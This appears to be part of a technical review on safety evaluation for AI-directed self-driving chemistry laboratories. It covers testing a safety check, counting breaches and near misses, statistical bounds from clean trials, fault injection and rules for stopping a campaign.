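With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the upper bound to 50%. While reviewing the results, it also realized that a failed measurement should count as missing, and started again with the 18 valid observations. Its best result was 67.8°, and it concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these ingredients. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can find and fix its own mistake. However, this mistake had visible symptoms, because the robot had failed to make a mixture and the search had moved away from good results,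 whereas a temperature limit that is too high causes no symptoms until something overheats.

Suppose a researcher asks for an 80 °C limit on the vessel, but the model writes a check on the temperature of the cooling jacket instead. The jacket water stays at 20 °C, so the check passes at every feed rate. The approval screen shows "temperature at or below 80 °C", which looks right, so the researcher approves it. Each run that happens to be safe then makes the check seem more trustworthy.

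Software engineers catch errors like this with test cases, and the same approach works here. Before the campaign, someone other than the agent writes down a few runs together with the correct verdict:

- a steady 2 mL/min, which must pass
- a steady 4 mL/min, which must fail
- 5 mL/min for 15 minutes, then 2 mL/min, which must fail although it ends at 62 °C

The laboratory feeds calculated temperature records for these runs into the check. A check of the jacket temperature would wrongly pass all of them, and a check of the final temperature would wrongly pass the last one. Either mistake would keep the campaign from starting. The tests take minutes and put no equipment at risk. They cover only the errors that someone thought of, so the vessel still needs an interlock whose setting the agent can't influence.

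### Knowledge of hazards and fluent mistakes

One argument for language-model agents is that a numerical optimiser contains no chemical knowledge. A Gaussian process fitted to feed rates and temperatures can't represent the fact that mixing bleach and acid releases chlorine gas, whereas that fact very likely appears many times in a language model's training data. At the Paterson dye plant, an agent with access to the company's own research could have warned the operators about the decomposition before they made the batch.

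Some recent campaigns show this breadth, though on ordinary problems. On the flow-chemistry platform, the operator's instructions allowed any light intensity from 0% to 100%, but the agent found from the hardware's description that the lamp had only five settings and planned around those. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent noticed that the isotope pattern in the weakest samples didn't fit the expected product. It recognised an impurity and reported those results as upper bounds. An optimiser that received only the size of the signal would have counted the impurity as product.

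The opposing worry is that a model can describe the physical world fluently without reliably understanding it. In a protein experiment, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide it to recognise the cause. A plan based on that mistake would read as well as a correct one. The silent errors that Cooper and colleagues describe are another form of this problem, as are the plans that scored well but did not pass in Sun and colleagues' test.

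How serious this is depends partly on what the agent can observe. In the droplet campaign, the agent saw the effect of the shifted light only as a missing number, and nobody told it the cause. On the flow-chemistry platform, the agent could open the raw spectrum of a run with zero yield. After the operator asked it to investigate, it confirmed that the instrument had worked and that there was no detectable product. Access to camera images and raw data makes it easier for the agent and its supervisors to catch a wrong explanation.

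Knowledge of hazards is most useful before a campaign begins, when acting on it takes little effort. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their system to a chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, which could assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits. A false alarm at that stage wastes a chemist's time, but a missed hazard can be disastrous if the chemist has stopped checking because the agent seems reliable.

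A laboratory can therefore let the agent add a hazard to the list, tighten a limit or stop the feed on its own, but allow only a person to remove a hazard or loosen a limit. The chemists should write their own list before they see the agent's, so that they don't copy its omissions.

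## Judging whether a campaign was safe

A campaign can finish without an accident because the agent stayed well inside the limits, because an interlock kept stopping it, or because it was lucky. Before the laboratory repeats the campaign or gives the agent a more dangerous reaction, someone has to work out from the records which of these it was.

### Why a count of breaches misleads

A simple count of failures gives an explosion the same weight as a spoiled sample. Counting only safety breaches still leaves out how far and for how long a vessel exceeded its safety limit.

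Suppose one campaign includes three one-hour runs at 3.05 mL/min, which rise just above 80 °C. Another includes one run that feeds 5 mL/min for 15 minutes and then 2 mL/min for 30 minutes.

| Measure (illustrative) | Three runs slightly too fast | One short burst |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 3 | 1 |
| Total time above 80 °C | 57 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Longest breach as a share of its run | 31% | 27% |
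| Highest temperature | 80.8 °C | 98 °C |

The laboratory needs to know how large each breach was, as well as how many there were and how long they lasted. The slow runs look worse by the first three measures, but an excess of less than 1 °C would probably do no harm, while reaching 98 °C could boil the solvent or start a decomposition.

The third measure is based on *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024). The paper argues that benchmarks usually add up the penalties for unsafe steps, which makes a few severe events look the same as many mild ones. It instead divides the length of the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps by the length of the run. In its example, two simulated agents enter a forbidden zone and receive similar total penalties, but one stays inside for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. This is a better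 measure of harm that builds up over time, such as exposure to a vapour. However, it ignores how far the agent went past the limit, so it ranks the two campaigns in the table in the wrong order.

Many benchmarks also score only the final policy, which leaves out safety violations during training. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, adds a measure of how far the average cost exceeded its limit during training. The algorithm P3O learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest violations on seven of them. On a task with a simulated humanoid, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself.

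### What to record

Published guidance for self-driving laboratories covers safety unevenly. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry* lists seven features to report, including throughput, precision and use of materials, but no measure of breaches or incidents. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for error rates at each step, variation within and between runs, and how the system failed and recovered.

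In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose four safety metrics: how often a constraint is broken, what share of hazardous actions the safety software intercepts, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state after a failure. They also want the log to record the agent's proposal, the software's decision and the device's response separately, so that people can tell a bad request from a faulty pump. They have yet to run their hardware and safety tests.

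UCSB's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines a near miss as any incident that could have escalated into an accident, including equipment failures and unexpected reactions. When an agent approaches the temperature limit on purpose, closeness to that limit is a poor test for near misses. A run that peaks at 77.8 °C as predicted is less worrying than one that peaks at 70 °C when its predicted upper bound was 66 °C. The laboratory should therefore count a near miss whenever a run exceeds its predicted upper bound or triggers an interlock.

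*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) reports both the number of breaches and the share of steps in which a corrective mechanism took over. Both figures are necessary. If an interlock stopped 9 out of 50 runs and the vessel never passed 80 °C, the interlock prevented a breach, but the agent was still choosing unsafe actions. A falling share of blocked actions may mean that the agent is learning or that the interlock is no longer receiving sensor readings.

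The log should record each human intervention and the reason for it, including the A-Lab's overnight alerts to graduate students. If a chemist cancelled five dangerous proposals, the lack of accidents is evidence about the agent and the chemist together, not about the agent alone.

*Trials and results.* An agent that ran the vessel at 1 mL/min 50 times would have an excellent safety record but learn almost nothing. Reports should give the number of trials and the quality of the final result alongside the safety figures, and someone has to check that the result is real. Sisson reports that the A-Lab's 2023 *Nature* paper, which announced dozens of new materials, later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer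 couldn't distinguish the two, so the system went on to the next reaction and would have logged the trial as a success.

*Safe-SDL* also recommends reporting incidents per hour of operation, grouped by severity. A laboratory should also report the rate per trial, because hours when the vessel is idle lower the hourly rate without making the trials safer.

### What fifty clean trials prove

Suppose a campaign of 50 trials has no breach. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of a breach, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n clean trials it is

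U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials, U is 5.8%. The "rule of three" approximates U by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives 6%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that medical researchers recommend such bounds for complications that haven't occurred yet, because a complication that doesn't occur in a small trial may still have a nonzero risk.

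The bound is weaker than it may sound, because a single clean campaign can't rule out a true breach rate of 5.8% at the 95% level. At that rate, 19 out of 20 campaigns of this length would have at least one breach.

| Rate to rule out, per trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |

Each figure is the smallest n for which the formula gives a bound below that rate. The rate in the last row would keep the risk of a 50-trial campaign at 1%. Showing that the rate is that low would take more than 20 months of continuous running at one hour per trial.

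Selective reporting makes even these figures too optimistic. With a 5% risk per trial, about one campaign in 13 is clean by luck. A laboratory that repeated its campaign until it got a clean one, and then published only that one, would have no evidence for its bound. Reports therefore have to include aborted campaigns.

Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, combines failure-free driving with earlier confidence from simulations, checks of the safety systems and the history of similar systems. For the vessel, suppose calorimetry makes a chemist 90% sure that a setting is practically free of risk, and the only alternative is a 5% risk per run. After 50 clean runs, the probability of the alternative falls from 10% to 0.8%. But if the alternative is a 0.5% risk, it falls only to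 8%, so confidence about small risks still comes almost entirely from the earlier evidence.

### Trials that are not alike

An exploring agent starts with gentle settings and moves towards the limit, so the risk may rise as the campaign goes on. Suppose the first 40 trials have practically no risk and the last 10 have a 5% risk each. The campaign then has a 60% chance of being clean. If it is, applying the formula to all 50 trials gives a bound of 5.8%, but only the last 10 test conditions near the limit, and 10 clean trials give a bound of 26%.

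If the risks differ between trials but are fixed in advance, 5.8% is still a valid bound on their average. The average is of little use in deciding whether to run the next trial, which may be the most dangerous so far. The agent also picks each setting after seeing the earlier results, so a repeat campaign would have a different mix of gentle and risky trials.

Trials that share equipment are not independent either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same formula for software that reads invoices, and warns that invoices from one supplier's template shouldn't count as separate trials. Likewise, fifty runs with one thermometer count as one test of whether that type of thermometer is reliable.

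Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording with each result an expiry date, the exact configuration that produced it and a list of what it depends on. If the laboratory replaced the vessel's thermometer, it would have to repeat the temperature checks but could keep the results on crystal form. If it replaced the language model, the old record would no longer show what the agent is likely to request. The scheme is sensible, but Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

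A laboratory that needs to bound the breach rate at one setting can stop exploring and repeat that setting. Fifty-nine runs without a breach would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5% for that setting on that equipment.

### Testing the predictions

Breaches are rare, so most of the evidence about the safety claim comes from comparing each run's peak temperature with its predicted upper bound. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, about 2 or 3 peaks out of 50 should exceed theirs. If many more do, the bounds are set too low, even if the vessel never came near 80 °C.

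The total number of peaks that exceed their bounds can hide a problem near the temperature limit. Suppose three peaks exceed their bounds, which is about the expected number, but all three are among the ten runs above 70 °C. If the bounds were right, the chance of three or more in those ten runs would be only about 1%, so people should check the hottest runs separately. They should also check the direction of the errors. Eight runs in a row that are hotter than the model's central prediction suggest drift or a wrong calibration, because the probability of this happening by chance is only 1 in 256.

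Reference runs at a known safe setting test for drift more directly. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that an optimiser may propose a condition it has already tried. However, nothing makes it do so at regular intervals, so the laboratory should schedule the repeats.

### Injecting faults

None of these checks shows what would happen if the pump stuck or the thermometer stopped updating, because most campaigns never include such a fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately causing faults in a controlled environment and recording how the safety software, the devices and the operators respond. They allow tests with the software's safety checks switched off only in simulation or in a set-up that has passed a risk assessment, and they say physical interlocks should stay active whenever real hardware is used.

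For the vessel, a technician could replace the reagent with water and use an electric heater to supply the heat of the reaction. One test might have the heater supply as much heat as the reaction would if the pump stuck at 5 mL/min when the contents were at 60 °C. By the vessel's equation, the contents would reach the interlock's 75 °C setting after 2.9 minutes and pass 80 °C about 70 seconds later. If the relay and heater take 90 seconds to respond, the interlock is too slow. Other tests could freeze the temperature reading, shift it by 5 °C or shut off the cooling water.

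Testers know how many faults they injected, so they can also estimate how often a filter misses a dangerous request. The filter would have to catch 299 varied faults without a miss to support the earlier assumption that it misses no more than one in 100. That is practical in simulation, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault that people chose. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also points out that developers may have already adjusted a system to pass the test. Someone outside the development team should therefore choose some of the faults and keep them secret.

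### When to pause, retreat or stop

Zhang and colleagues give rules for an emergency during a run. Their software blocks further actions and moves the equipment to a safe state if a safety reading is missing or out of date, a device stops responding, or the remaining margin gets too small. A campaign also needs rules for what happens between runs. The laboratory should set these rules before the first trial and record any later change, because people who have seen a promising yield may be tempted to explain away a warning.

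| What happens (illustrative) | Response |
|---|---|
| A safety reading is missing or more than 20 seconds old | Stop the feed at once |
| At a new setting, the reading is more than 2 °C above the upper bound | Pause, widen the bounds and repeat a cooler setting |
| A repeated setting reads more than 4 °C above or below its first result | Pause, find the cause and return to the starting safe set |
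| An interlock acts or the contents pass 80 °C | End the campaign until people have found and removed the cause |
| Ten trials bring no measurable improvement, or the trials run out | End the campaign and confirm the best setting with repeats |

The 4 °C in the third rule comes from the allowance for measurement error. Two readings that are each within 2 °C of the true temperature can differ by at most 4 °C, so a larger difference means something has changed or the allowance is wrong.

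In the following log, the starting safe set is a feed rate of 1 mL/min. At that rate, the peak temperature would stay below 80 °C unless the jacket lost two thirds of its cooling. As before, the upper bounds assume that the peak rises by at most 25 °C for each extra mL/min.

| Trial (illustrative) | Feed rate | Upper bound | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 mL/min | 50.0 °C | 40.0 °C | Continue |
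| 2 | 2.00 mL/min | 67.0 °C | 60.1 °C | Continue |
| 3 | 2.60 mL/min | 77.1 °C | 72.0 °C | Continue |
| 4 | 2.70 mL/min | 76.5 °C | 74.1 °C | Continue |
| 5, scheduled repeat | 2.00 mL/min | 62.1 °C | 65.1 °C | Pause |
| 6, after repair | 1.00 mL/min | 50.0 °C | 40.2 °C | Continue |
| 7 | 2.00 mL/min | 72.2 °C | 60.3 °C | Continue |
| 8 | 2.50 mL/min | 77.3 °C | 70.2 °C | Continue |

In trial 5, the thermometer reads 5 °C higher than it did at the same feed rate in trial 2. If the thermometer has started to read 5 °C too high, there is no danger. If the cooling water is 5 °C warmer, another run at 2.70 mL/min would reach 79 °C. If the pump is delivering too much or the jacket has lost some of its cooling, that run would reach almost 81 °C unless an interlock stopped it. The agent can't distinguish these cases with only one reading, so it withdraws every certified setting above 1 mL/min and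 asks for help.

A technician finds that a second thermometer agrees with the first, the water is still at 20 °C and the reservoir has lost the expected amount of reagent. That leaves a fault in the cooling, which turns out to be a partly closed valve. After someone opens it, the agent repeats the trials at 1 and 2 mL/min and gets the same readings as before. It then increases the rate again without relying on trials 3 and 4. The laboratory also raises the assumed slope from 25 to 30 °C per mL/min, which is steep enough to allow for a jacket that has lost a third of its cooling.

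The campaign uses three trials for the repeat and the return to 2 mL/min, and after a fourth the agent has still not got back to 2.70. Those extra trials are worth it to avoid a breach. The check can still fail, because errors of 2 °C in opposite directions could hide a real rise of 4 °C. Repeating the setting two or three times would reduce this risk if the errors were random.

### Incident reports from other laboratories

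One laboratory runs too few trials to learn much about rare accidents. Data from other laboratories would help, but little is available. The ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *laboratory lessons learned* (2020) reports that nobody knows how often laboratory incidents happen, even where people do the work. It introduces an American Chemical Society form for reporting injuries, losses and near misses.

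Public data on automated laboratories are scarcer still, and there seems to be no open collection of their incidents. *Safe-SDL* lists overheating caused by AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and lapses in biological containment, but gives no counts, dates or laboratory names. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against accidents "that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures" but doesn't report how common either is.

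An accident at Texas Tech University in 2010 shows what can go wrong when near misses stay private. R&D World reports that a graduate student made about 100 times his laboratory's informal limit of an explosive compound, and he lost three fingers when it detonated. The same research group had already had two near misses, neither of which the university had formally documented. In one of them, which the injured student had seen, someone had mistakenly scaled a preparation up to 30 grams.

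A self-driving laboratory can document its near misses more easily than a conventional one, because its software already records each command and reading. A report of near misses should also give the number of trials or hours in which nothing went wrong, because three overheated runs in 50 trials would call for a very different response from three in 5,000.
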